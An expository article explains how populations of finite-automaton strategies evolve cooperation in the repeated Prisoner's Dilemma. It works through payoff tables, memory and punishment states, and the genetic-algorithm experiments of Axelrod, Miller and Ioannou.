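# Coevolving automata in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: how cooperation arises and whether it needs punishment

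## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and strategies written as automata

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players meet many times and each time choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Economists, political scientists and biologists use the game to study how cooperation can last between self-interested parties when no outside authority enforces their promises. In one branch of this work, each strategy is a small automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. A computer pairs automata from a population to play, copies the ones that score well and alters some of the copies at random. The economist John H. Miller ran early experiments of this kind at the end of the 1980s, and cooperation appeared in the populations although nobody had designed it. Researchers have since argued about why it appears, why it so often breaks down, and whether it depends on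 strategies that punish defectors.

### The game played once

In a single round, each player's points depend on both players' choices. The first number in each cell is the row player's points, and the second is the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is therefore the dominant action, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. If both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

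The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. Ioannou (2013) explains in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* that defecting against a cooperator must have the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating against a defector. When the game repeats, the payoff for mutual cooperation must also exceed the average of the highest and lowest payoffs, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here the payoff for mutual cooperation is 3 and the average is 2.5.

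### Repetition and the threat of defection

In a repeated game, a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. The standard model has no last round, which Rubinstein (1998), in *Complexity Considerations in Repeated Games*, prefers to interpret as the players believing after every round that another will follow. The usual measure of success is the long-run average payoff per round.

Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects, and from then on defect for good. A player who defects first gets 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, so their long-run average is at most 1 instead of 3. The threat can also deter less patient players. If a point in the next round is worth only a fraction δ of a point now, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more, and as long as both players cooperate,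 the threat is never carried out.

In theory, cooperation breaks down when both players know which round is last. Neither can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Their choices in the round before then cannot affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* starts from the puzzle that every equilibrium of the finite game is defection throughout, yet people in experiments do cooperate to some extent.

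The endless game, by contrast, has too many equilibria. If a repeating sequence of the four outcomes gives each player an average of at least 1, which a player can always secure by defecting in every round, then some Nash equilibrium produces those averages. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. In such an equilibrium, the players follow the agreed sequence, and if one departs from it, the other defects for ever. The sequence can be steady cooperation, permanent defection by both, or taking turns at exploitation, which averages 2.5 each. It can also be a three-round cycle in which the first player always cooperates and the second defects twice, which gives the first an average of 1 and the second about 4.3. The first player gains nothing by departing from the cycle, since permanent defection also averages 1. The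 threat of later defection therefore explains how cooperation can hold, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation over any of the other patterns.

### What an automaton is

A strategy for the repeated game is a complete plan: it fixes an action after every possible history. Such plans can be enormous, and the automaton is a compact way of writing some of them down. The type in use here is the Moore machine, which Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines by four items:

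- a finite set of states, Q;
- a starting state, q₀, which belongs to Q;
- an output function, f, which assigns to each state one action, cooperate (C) or defect (D);
- a transition rule, τ, which assigns a next state to each pair of a current state and an action by the opponent.

In round one the automaton plays f(q₀). If the opponent plays a, the automaton moves to state τ(q₀, a) and plays f(τ(q₀, a)) in round two, and so on. The transition function τ takes only the current state and the opponent's action as inputs, because the state already determines the automaton's own action.

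Five automata come up throughout the literature. Two have one state, and the other three have a cooperating state, c, in which they start, and a defecting state, d.

| Automaton | State | Action | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | d | D | d | d |
| Always Cooperate | c | C | c | c |
| Tit for Tat | c | C | c | d |
| | d | D | c | d |
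| Grim Trigger | c | C | c | d |
| | d | D | d | d |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | c | C | c | d |
| | d | D | d | c |

Tit for Tat copies the opponent's last action. Grim Trigger, the strategy in the threat above, defects for ever once the opponent has defected. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift keeps its action after a good payoff (3 or 5) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 1). The bad payoffs occur exactly when the opponent defects, so this strategy changes its action whenever the opponent has just defected.

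All three two-state automata stay in the cooperating state as long as the opponent cooperates and leave it at the first defection. They differ only in when they return. Tit for Tat returns when the opponent cooperates, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift returns when the opponent defects again, and Grim Trigger never returns.

More elaborate strategies need more states. A strategy that answers a defection with exactly three rounds of defection and then returns to cooperation needs at least four, because it has to count the rounds. Some strategies cannot be written as a finite automaton at all. *Complexity Considerations in Repeated Games* gives the example of a player who cooperates once, defects once, cooperates once, defects twice, cooperates once, defects three times, and so on. The runs of defection eventually become too long for any fixed number of states to count.

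### A match, round by round

Here is Win-Stay, Lose-Shift against Always Defect.

| Round | State of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | State of Always Defect | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | d | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 2 | d | d | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 3 | c | d | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 4 | d | d | D, D | 1, 1 |

In round 3 both automata are back in the states they had in round 1. Their states alone determine play, so the match repeats rounds 1 and 2 forever. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift averages (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 points per round, and Always Defect averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

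The same thing happens with any two automata. Their joint state is the pair of states they are currently in. If one automaton has m states and the other n, only m × n joint states exist, so after at most m × n rounds some joint state must come up a second time. The joint state determines both actions and the next joint state, so play then repeats what followed the first occurrence. Neyman uses this argument to show that the cycle lasts at most m × n rounds. Two automata with two states each repeat themselves within four rounds, and two with eight states each within 64.

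The long-run average is then the sum of the payoffs over one cycle divided by the cycle's length. Rounds before the cycle starts do not affect it. When Grim Trigger plays Always Defect, it is exploited in the first round and both defect from then on, so both average 1. In a match of fixed length, the opening rounds still affect the average slightly. Over 200 rounds, the length Ioannou uses, Grim Trigger averages 0.995 and Always Defect 1.02.

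Cycles can be less obvious than these. *Complexity Considerations in Repeated Games* pairs the four-state automaton that defects for three rounds after a defection with a two-state automaton that cooperates until the opponent cooperates, then defects until the opponent defects. After the first round, the second automaton does the opposite of Tit for Tat. Both automata return to their starting states in round 6, after the outcomes CC, CD, DD, DC and DC. With the payoffs used here, the first automaton averages 14/5 = 2.8 per round and the second 9/5 = 1.8.

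The same method gives the long-run average of each named automaton (row) against each other one (column):

| | Always Defect | Always Cooperate | Tit for Tat | Grim Trigger | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Defect** | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Always Cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Tit for Tat** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Grim Trigger** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Win-Stay, Lose-Shift** | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

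The four automata that start by cooperating cannot be told apart by their scores against one another. Only a defector brings out the difference.

### Why game theorists turned to automata

Ordinary game theory lets players choose from all possible strategies, which is very unrealistic in a repeated game. Neyman points out that writing down the number of strategies in a hundred-round Prisoner's Dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. No real player considers them all, and many are too complicated for anyone to carry out. Aumann (1981), in *Survey of repeated games*, suggested using finite automata to model players with limited abilities, and Ioannou credits Aumann as the first to do so.

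Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, applied the suggestion to the game with a known last round. To defect only at the end, an automaton must use its states to count the rounds. Automata with fewer states than the game has rounds cannot do this, so the argument for defecting in every round, which reasons backward from the last one, fails. Neyman's result also covers automata with many more states than rounds. In that equilibrium, the players open with a coded sequence of moves that each must repeat correctly, which uses up the states they would need for counting. They then cooperate in nearly all the remaining rounds.

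Rubinstein had a different reason for using automata, the economist Herbert Simon's complaint that economics ignores how people actually reach and carry out decisions. The 1986 paper assumes that rules of behaviour take effort to operate and that players prefer simple ones. Rubinstein, and later Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, therefore treated each state of an automaton as a disadvantage to the player (a later section covers the effect on cooperation). Rubinstein conceded that describing a person as a machine is somewhat artificial, but defended it because there was no better established tool. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls the automaton an abstract description of a mental process, with states that are states of mind.

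Restricting players to automata does not by itself remove any of the folk theorem's equilibria in the endless game. A player can carry out any of the theorem's patterns with one state for each step of the agreed sequence and one more for permanent defection. The model also limits only how players execute a strategy. Rubinstein says that it leaves out the effort of working out which strategy is best, so the players still choose their simple rules perfectly. The evolutionary models drop the assumption of perfect choice. Aumann (1995), in *Rationality and Bounded Rationality*, lists the evolutionary approach to optimization alongside automata among the main ideas about limited players, and Miller's experiments combine these two approaches.

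### Copying strategies instead of organisms

These models borrow their terms from biology. An automaton's fitness is its average score in matches against the current population. Selection means that automata with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation, and mutation is a random change in a copy. Ioannou interprets this process as learning, in which people imitate strategies that have done well for others and occasionally experiment. Only a few people switch at a time, because information is incomplete and switching is costly, so a strategy that works today will probably keep working for a while.

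Suppose a population has 30 automata, half playing Tit for Tat and half Always Defect. Each plays everyone, including a copy of itself, and leaves copies in proportion to its score. From the table, Tit for Tat averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and Always Defect averages 1. Tit for Tat therefore has 20 of the 30 places in the next generation and about 25 in the one after. Cooperation takes over through selection alone, without any automaton reasoning about the game.

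If Always Cooperate replaces Tit for Tat, the result reverses. Always Cooperate averages 1.5 and Always Defect 3, so the number of cooperators falls from 15 to 10 and then to about 5. The population's average score starts at 2.25 and sinks towards 1 as the defectors run out of cooperators to exploit. Selection favours strategies that outscore the others currently present, which can lower everyone's score.

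Mutation creates new strategies by editing an automaton's table. Changing one entry in Tit for Tat, so that the defecting state no longer returns to cooperation when the opponent cooperates, produces Grim Trigger. Changing another, so that the defecting state returns to cooperation when the opponent defects, turns Grim Trigger into Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. In a population where everyone already cooperates, all three automata score 3, as does Always Cooperate, so selection does not favor any of them over the others until a defector appears.

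## What memory and punishment mean for an automaton

An automaton's current state is its only record of the past. Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift have two states each, but they use the past differently. The claim that populations of automata reach cooperation without memory-based punishment can therefore be true or false, depending on what counts as memory and punishment.

### States and memory length

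Memory length is the number of past rounds needed to determine a strategy's next action. Tit for Tat needs only the opponent's last move, so its memory length is one. Grim Trigger has two states, like Tit for Tat, but it defects forever once the opponent has defected. Even if the opponent has cooperated for the last hundred rounds, Grim Trigger's next action depends on whether the opponent defected before then. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift changes its action after every defection by the opponent, so it cooperates if the opponent has defected an even number of times since the match began. Predicting Grim Trigger or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift from the opponent's moves alone can therefore require the whole history.

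Grim Trigger needs only one round of memory if the player remembers its own last move as well as the opponent's. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, distinguish reactive strategies, which respond only to the opponent's last move, from memory-one strategies, which respond to both players' last moves. They describe a memory-one strategy by its probability of cooperating after each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. Tit for Tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), Grim Trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). As long as nobody makes mistakes, a Grim Trigger player can tell from its own defection in the last round that it was already defecting for good. But if two players following (1, 0, 0, 0) are defecting and both cooperate by accident in the same round, they keep cooperating, whereas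 the two-state automaton stays in its defecting state.

The same reasoning covers every two-state automaton whose states play different actions, because its last action identifies the state it was in. The reasoning can fail with three states, as in the following automaton, which starts in state a.

| State | Action | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
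| a | C | b | a |
| b | C | a | d |
| d | D | a | d |

While both players cooperate, the automaton alternates between states a and b, and its behaviour doesn't show which state it is in. If the opponent then defects, the automaton ignores the defection in state a but defects in return in state b. To predict the response, an observer would have to count the whole run of cooperation, however long. The strategy comes from Gaffney, Harper and Knight (2019), *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. They attach actions to the transitions between states rather than to the states, so they need only two states for this strategy and one for Tit for Tat.

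Gaffney and colleagues find no close connection between an automaton's number of states and its memory length. Their algorithm looks for two states that respond differently but can be reached by the same run of moves. If such a run can be longer than the square of the number of states, it can be arbitrarily long, and the automaton has infinite memory. Of the 17 automata they tested from a public library of strategies, 13 had infinite memory, including all four with two states. The three with three states had memories of only two or three rounds.

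A strategy with a short memory can need a large table but only a small automaton. Two players can produce 4 histories in one round and 16 in two, so a strategy that looks back two rounds needs a table of 16 entries. Murase and Baek (2019), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, shrink such tables into automata. They sort the histories into those after which the strategy cooperates and those after which it defects. They then split any group whose members lead to different groups after the same move by the opponent, and repeat this until no group needs splitting.

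Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after the opponent defects twice in a row, shows how this works. It defects after 4 of the 16 possible two-round histories and cooperates after the other 12. In 4 of those 12, the opponent has just defected, so one more defection will bring retaliation, while in the other 8 it will not. These three groups of histories become the automaton's three states. The same method reduces Tit for Tat's four histories to two states. Some automata can't be converted back into a table of this kind. Murase and Baek give the example of Contrite Tit for Tat, which tracks whether each player is in good standing. It has four states, but no table based on a finite number of past rounds can reproduce it.

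### Accessible states

Ioannou measures an automaton's complexity by the number of its accessible states, which are the states it can reach from its starting state under some sequence of the opponent's actions. One of Ioannou's examples is an automaton that cooperates until the opponent has defected seven times in a row, and then defects forever. It needs eight states, one for each count from zero to six and one for permanent defection. If everyone else in the population plays Always Cooperate, this automaton never leaves its starting state. All eight states are still accessible, because the definition does not require the population to include an opponent who would trigger them.

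An automaton can also have inaccessible states, which play never reaches. Ioannou's program stores every automaton as a string with room for eight states, so a string for the two-state Tit for Tat has six inaccessible states, and changing their entries has no effect on play. The program can store this automaton in about 246 trillion ways, because the unused entries can vary and the states can be numbered in any order.

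### How many automata there are

Each state of a two-state automaton has 2 possible actions, 2 possible next states if the opponent cooperates, and 2 if the opponent defects. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities per state, and 8 × 8 = 64 automata with a fixed starting state. Wolfram (2026), in *Games between Programs*, gives the formula (2s²)^s for s states.

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, count 26 distinct strategies among the 64 two-state automata. In 32 of the 64, both states play the same action, so the automaton always cooperates or always defects. Another 8 do the same because they can never leave their starting state. The other 24 are all different, and the two one-state automata, Always Cooperate and Always Defect, bring the total to 26. Because 20 of the 64 are equivalent to Always Defect, a program that fills in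 two-state tables at random will make nearly a third of its first population unconditional defectors.

Computer scientists have counted the larger cases for a different purpose. They study which input sequences leave a machine in an "accepting" state. If accepting stands for cooperating, two machines that accept the same sequences are the same strategy. Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit computed such counts in *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*, and *Counting distinct n-state DFAs* (2024) lists the running totals shown in the last column here.

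| States | Automata with a fixed starting state | Distinct strategies with at most this many states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 26 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 1,054 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 57,068 |
| 5 | 312,500,000 | 3,762,374 |

With eight states the formula gives 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion. Ioannou's strings also specify the starting state, which raises the number to 2⁵⁹. A run with 30 automata and ten new ones in each of 500 generations tries about 5,000 of them, so evolution in these models samples only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

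### Retaliation, refusal and recognition

Retaliation means defecting because the opponent defected earlier in the same match. Automata differ in how long they retaliate, and this determines whether defecting against them earns more than cooperating. If an automaton answers a defection with k rounds of defection and then cooperates again, Always Defect earns 5 once and then 1 in each of the k rounds, an average of (5 + k)/(k + 1) per round.

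| Rounds of defection in response | Average of Always Defect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 2 |
| For ever | 1 |

Steady cooperation earns 3 a round, so one round of retaliation exactly cancels the gain from defecting, and only a longer punishment makes defection a loss. Zagorsky and colleagues call the strategy that retaliates for one round Forgiver. It does well in their version of the game, where players take turns and make mistakes. Wolfram played all the distinct two-state machines (22 by his slightly lower count) against one another. Grim Trigger had the best long-run average payoff, and Tit for Tat ranked far down the list. Because the field was fixed, with one copy of each machine, this ranking doesn't show which strategies would spread.

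A punishment state is a defecting state that an automaton enters only after the opponent has defected. In Grim Trigger this is state d. When two Grim Triggers meet, neither ever enters it, and Rubinstein points out that each player could remove the state without changing either player's payoff. The state still matters to an opponent considering defecting.

Refusing to deal with a partner is different from punishing them. In the standard game, though, players can withhold cooperation only by defecting, which lowers a cooperating opponent's score by 3 points and raises the defector's by 2, so avoiding a bad partner looks the same as exploiting a good one. A third action makes it possible to distinguish the two. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) models players who can cooperate, defect or opt out of the round, and shows that a strategy that responds only to the last round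 then needs at most three states, one for each action.

Defection can also serve as a handshake by which an automaton recognises its own kind. Tat for Tit opens with defection and changes its action whenever the opponent has just defected. Two copies both defect in round one, both switch, and cooperate from then on. Always Cooperate never defects, so Tat for Tit never switches against it and scores 5 points in every round. Its defections in that match are therefore not retaliation.

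An automaton that uses a handshake still needs to retaliate. Suppose it opens with a secret sequence of moves and then cooperates forever with anyone who plays the same sequence. A mutant that copies the sequence and then defects earns 5 in every later round. To stop the mutant, the automaton must keep tracking its opponent's moves after the handshake and respond to defection.

### Three readings of the claim

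"Cooperation without memory-based punishment" can mean at least three things:

- (a) Unplanned punishment: nobody designs or imposes the punishment, and selection produces strategies that punish.
- (b) Idle punishment: punishment states exist, but cooperators never enter them when they meet one another.
- (c) No reaction: no automaton responds to past play at all.

The evolutionary models are built to study unplanned punishment. In *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Miller has players submit automata and revise them through an explicit evolutionary process, with no authority that penalises defectors. If retaliators spread in such a population, they do so because they score well. On this reading the claim is true, but it concerns where the punishment comes from, and the automata themselves can punish as harshly as Grim Trigger.

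Ioannou distinguishes open-loop automata, which ignore what the opponent does, from closed-loop automata, which respond to it. In runs with error rates of 0 and 1 percent, the winning automata varied a great deal, but all were closed-loop. Ioannou also measures cooperation reciprocity, the share of accessible states that answer cooperation with cooperation, and defection reciprocity, the share that answer defection with defection.

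| | Cooperation reciprocity | Defection reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 0 | 1 |
| Always Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 |
| Grim Trigger | ½ | 1 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | ½ | ½ |

An automaton can have high defection reciprocity without retaliating. Always Defect, for example, has the highest possible value, but it defects whatever its opponent does.

In many cooperative populations, the automata can punish but never do. Among Grim Triggers, for example, everyone cooperates and earns 3 per round. But if the punishment state disappears, Grim Trigger becomes Always Cooperate, and a single Always Defect earns 5 per round instead of 1. Cooperation among Grim Triggers therefore depends on a state that none of them uses, and selection does not preserve that state until a defector appears.

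### A population that cannot react

The reading on which no automaton reacts to the past is the strongest, and a short calculation tests it. Allow only the two one-state automata, and let each meet opponents at random from a large population. If a share x of the population plays Always Cooperate and the rest play Always Defect, the average payoffs per round are:

- Always Cooperate: 3x + 0(1 − x) = 3x
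- Always Defect: 5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 4x

Defection is ahead by 1 + x, which is positive for every x and grows with the share of cooperators. Always Cooperate therefore declines from any starting mix, as it did from an even split in the earlier population of 30. Even with 99 percent cooperators at the start, only about 42 percent are left after nine generations.

Defection is the dominant action in every Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the exact payoffs, so it earns more than cooperation against any mixture of cooperators and defectors. Baek and colleagues start from the observation that evolution favours defection in a well-mixed population without repetition.

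Adding states does not help cooperation if the automata ignore their opponents' moves. An open-loop automaton plays a fixed sequence of moves, such as cooperating in every other round. If its opponent is also open-loop, replacing any cooperation with a defection gains 2 points when the opponent cooperates in that round and 1 when the opponent defects, and it does not change the opponent's later moves. Always Defect therefore outscores every other open-loop automaton, so under random matching cooperation cannot last in a population where no automaton reacts to the past.

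An automaton that never reacts can still do well if others retaliate. Suppose half the population plays Tit for Tat, 20 percent Always Cooperate and 30 percent Always Defect. Over long matches, Always Cooperate averages 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 per round. Always Defect averages 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.8, because it gets only 1 from Tit for Tat. Always Cooperate beats Always Defect whenever the share of Tit for Tat is above (1 + a)/3, where a is the share of Always Cooperate. Unconditional cooperators therefore benefit from punishment they never carry out, but the more of them there are, the more Tit for Tat is needed to protect them.

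The proof against unreactive cooperation assumes random matching, so cooperators and defectors have the same chance x of meeting a cooperator. If cooperators instead meet a cooperator with probability p and defectors with probability q, cooperation earns more whenever 3p is greater than 1 + 4q. This requires q to be below one half and p to be well above q. Such a gap can arise when automata mostly meet their neighbours or exchange signals before play.

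## Coevolution: Miller's experiments with a genetic algorithm

The first computer experiments to evolve strategies included no neighbourhoods or signalling, so cooperation could last only among strategies that react to past play. The experiments could show whether selection produces such strategies from random ones.

Miller's experiments used the genetic algorithm, a search method that the computer scientist John Holland developed in the 1970s. The programmer writes every candidate solution as a string of symbols. Besides selection and mutation, the method uses crossover, which cuts two strings at the same place and swaps the ends.

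### Axelrod's fixed opponents

The political scientist Axelrod (1987) was the first to apply a genetic algorithm to a game, in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The opponents came from a tournament, won by Tit for Tat, in which academics and computer hobbyists had entered 62 programs. Strategies' scores against eight of these programs explained 98 percent of the variance in their scores against the whole field, so Axelrod used those eight as fixed opponents.

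The evolving strategies based each move on the previous three rounds. Three rounds have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a strategy needs one letter, C or D, for each. Six more letters specify three imaginary rounds before the match, so that the strategy has a history on which to base its opening moves. A strategy is therefore a string of 70 letters, and about 10²¹ such strings exist.

The program drew 20 random strings and had each play 151 rounds against each of the eight opponents, for a total of about 24,000 rounds per generation. A string with an average score got one mating, a string one standard deviation above the average got two, and a string one standard deviation below got none. Each pair of parents had two children, with about one crossover and half a mutation per string on average. If a string of 70 Cs mates with a string of 70 Ds and the cut falls after the third letter,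 one child has three Cs followed by 67 Ds and the other has the reverse. A run lasted 50 generations, and Axelrod did 40 runs.

The median member of the evolved populations scored as well as Tit for Tat. Most of the evolved strategies made the same choice as Tit for Tat 95 percent of the time. They kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation, answered an unprovoked defection with a defection, and went on cooperating once both sides were cooperating again. After three rounds of mutual defection they kept defecting.

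In 11 of the 40 runs the median strategy did clearly better than Tit for Tat, scoring at least 450 points compared with 428. Mutual cooperation with every opponent in every round would have earned 453. These strategies defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, and chose their later moves according to the opponent's reply. They exploited the one opponent of the eight that was exploitable. They returned to mutual cooperation with most of the others, though their approach led to somewhat less cooperation with two of them. When Axelrod gave each child only one parent, which rules out crossover, only 5 of 40 runs produced a median strategy that did this well.

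The remaining runs had settled on a good strategy and could not reach a better one. A population that plays like Tit for Tat easily produces a mutant that opens with a defection. But that defection loses points unless the rest of the string already uses the opponent's reply, so the mutant's line dies out before it can acquire the instructions to do so.

The exploiters depended on one gullible opponent that stayed in the environment in a fixed proportion, so Axelrod did not think they were better strategies in general. If the opponents had reproduced according to their scores, the gullible one would have become rare and the exploiters would have lost their advantage.

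### When the opponents evolve too

Axelrod's study includes ten runs in which the 20 strings played one another, although Ioannou describes it as confined to a fixed environment. Against fixed opponents, a string earns the same in generation 50 as in generation 1, so a rising average means better strategies. In a coevolving population, an unchanged string can go from best to worst because the strings around it have changed. The average can also fall, as it did in the earlier population of Always Cooperate and Always Defect.

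Cooperation also fell at first in Axelrod's runs. In a random population, few strategies respond to what the opponent does, and the best move against an unresponsive opponent is to defect. The average payoff is 2.25 if all four outcomes of a round are equally likely, but against opponents that cooperate half the time, Always Defect earns 3 and Always Cooperate 1.5. The defectors spread, and the cooperation in the starting population disappeared. After ten or twenty generations the trend reversed. Some strings had begun to cooperate with those that cooperated with them, and they did very well with each other while losing little to the defectors. Average scores rose as these strings took over.

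A simple calculation shows how few reciprocators the reversal needs. Suppose one Tit for Tat player faces 19 copies of Always Defect in matches of 151 rounds, and no player is matched against itself. Tit for Tat loses the first round of each match and earns 150 points per match, or 2,850 in total, slightly less than the 2,873 each defector earns. If a second Tit for Tat replaces one of the defectors, each Tit for Tat earns 453 points from the other and 3,153 in total, while each defector earns only 2,877.

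### Miller's automata

Strings that look back three rounds cannot represent some simple strategies, such as giving up on an opponent after four defections in a row. Ioannou credits Miller and R. E. Marks with removing this limit by evolving automata instead, in populations whose members played one another.

Miller circulated the model as a Santa Fe Institute working paper in 1989 and published it as an article in 1996. In the article, the players are "metaplayers" who submit automata instead of playing the game themselves, and evolution represents their learning, as in Ioannou's model.

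Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock (1994) describe Miller's model in *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* and use his encoding of automata in their own. Each of Miller's automata has 16 states and is encoded in 148 bits. Four bits give the starting state, and each state takes nine more: one for its action, four for the next state if the opponent cooperates, and four for the next state if the opponent defects. Every automaton plays 150 rounds against every other and against a copy of itself.

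Because each automaton also plays a copy of itself, the first reciprocator to appear can already spread. In the example of 19 defectors, a lone Tit for Tat was 23 points behind without that match. With it, and with 150 rounds per match, Tit for Tat earns 3,281 points and the defectors 3,004 each. The extra match is not enough for a lone Always Cooperate, which earns 450 points from its copy and nothing from anyone else, while each defector earns 3,600.

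Miller compared perfect reporting, in which each automaton receives the opponent's true move, with imperfect reporting, in which the report is sometimes wrong. A false report is a perception error, and the automaton moves to its next state as if the opponent had done the opposite. A single false report between two copies of Tit for Tat is enough to start a series of alternating defections.

The populations went through the same fall and recovery as Axelrod's. According to Smucker and colleagues, the average payoff first dropped as nasty players eliminated naive cooperators. Automata that could cooperate among themselves and punish defectors then evolved and took over. Hoffmann (2000), in *Twenty Years on*, a review of this literature, reports that reciprocal cooperation arose after only a few generations. About 44 percent of the evolved behaviour traits responded to cooperation with cooperation,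 and about 70 percent responded to defection with defection. Only 3 percent were triggers, which lock the automaton into a fixed course for the rest of the match.

Hoffmann adds that there was less cooperation when 5 percent of moves were misreported, but that no defecting strategies evolved. Ioannou and Nompelis (2009), in *Algorithmic Bounded Rationality, Optimality And Noise*, likewise conclude that false reports did not drastically hinder cooperation in Miller's model, though Ioannou's own populations later proved much more fragile when automata made errors. Miller's abstract stresses a different but compatible finding, that the two treatments led to significantly different strategies. Under perfect reporting, a cooperating pair never leaves its cooperating states, so the entries for all the other states go untested. False reports push automata into those other states, and their entries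 begin to affect the score. Hoffmann reports that Miller's automata had fewer unused traits under imperfect reporting.

### The procedure step by step

Ioannou's later model follows the same plan, and its procedure is simple enough to work through by hand. It allows eight states where Miller allowed sixteen, though Ioannou also ran it with sixteen and got the same results. Each automaton is a string of 25 elements. The first names the starting state. The other 24 form eight groups of three, one for each state, giving the action (1 for cooperate, 0 for defect), the next state if the opponent cooperates, and the next state if the opponent defects. Here is Tit for Tat:

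| Start | State 0 | State 1 | States 2 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 each |

State 0 is the cooperating state and state 1 the defecting one.

A run then goes like this:

1. The program fills in 30 strings at random.
2. Each automaton plays 200 rounds against every other and against its own copy. That makes 465 matches, or 93,000 rounds.
3. The 20 automata with the highest scores go into the next generation unchanged.
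4. For the other ten places, the program draws ten pairs from the old population, with better odds for higher scores, and copies the better automaton of each pair.
5. Each element of these ten copies has a 4 percent chance of changing, which comes to one change per string on average.
6. The new population of 30 returns to step 2, for 500 generations in all.

Ioannou repeated this 30 times for each treatment and averaged the results.

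The random start is not entirely neutral, because random tables for two-state automata often produce unconditional defectors. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a similar bias towards simple strategies in a larger, related type of automaton. With only 30 automata, the chance makeup of the first generation also limits which strategies can evolve later.

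The effect of a mutation depends on which element changes and on its new value. Switching the sixth element from 0 to 1 turns Tit for Tat into Grim Trigger. If the first element changes from 0 to 1 instead, the automaton opens with a defection and then copies its opponent, so two copies of this mutant defect against each other forever. But if the first element changes to 5, the automaton starts in a state that Tit for Tat never uses. It defects there once, moves to state 0 whatever the opponent does, and plays Tit for Tat from then on. Two copies of this mutant defect in round one and cooperate in every later round.

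Six of Tit for Tat's eight states are inaccessible, so only its first seven elements affect how it plays. Mutation leaves all seven unchanged with probability 0.96⁷, and therefore about 75 percent of mutated copies play exactly as their parent did, though entries in their unused states may have changed.

Ioannou's procedure has no crossover. Smucker and colleagues, who also kept the best 20 of 30 players, cut and recombined the strings at every mating and flipped each bit with a probability of 0.005. Crossover can produce children quite unlike either parent. In Ioannou's notation, Tit for Tat and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift differ only in the sixth and seventh elements, which are 0 1 in Tit for Tat and 1 0 in Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. A cut between these elements gives one child with 0 0 and another with 1 1. The first retaliates for one round and then cooperates again, like Forgiver. The second is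 Grim Trigger, which, unlike either parent, never returns to cooperation after the opponent defects.

### What the error-free runs produced

Ioannou and Nompelis used an earlier version of this design, with 40 runs per treatment and matches of random length that averaged 200 rounds. Without errors, the average payoff fell for about six generations, recovered, and settled around 2.8 points per round, reaching 2.85 in the last generation.

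An average payoff of 2.85 is about what one would expect from a population that cooperates fully apart from its newest members. Full cooperation would give 3, but if 29 automata cooperate with one another and punish a thirtieth that always defects, the population averages about 2.87. In a population of Tit for Tat, a copy will defect unprovoked if a mutation changes its starting state, the action of state 0, or the entry that keeps it in state 0 after cooperation. The chance of this is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5 percent, so the ten copies made each generation include about one such defector.

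The populations did not become uniform. In the last generation, two automata from the same population still differed in about four of their 25 elements. Each automaton used about six of its eight states.

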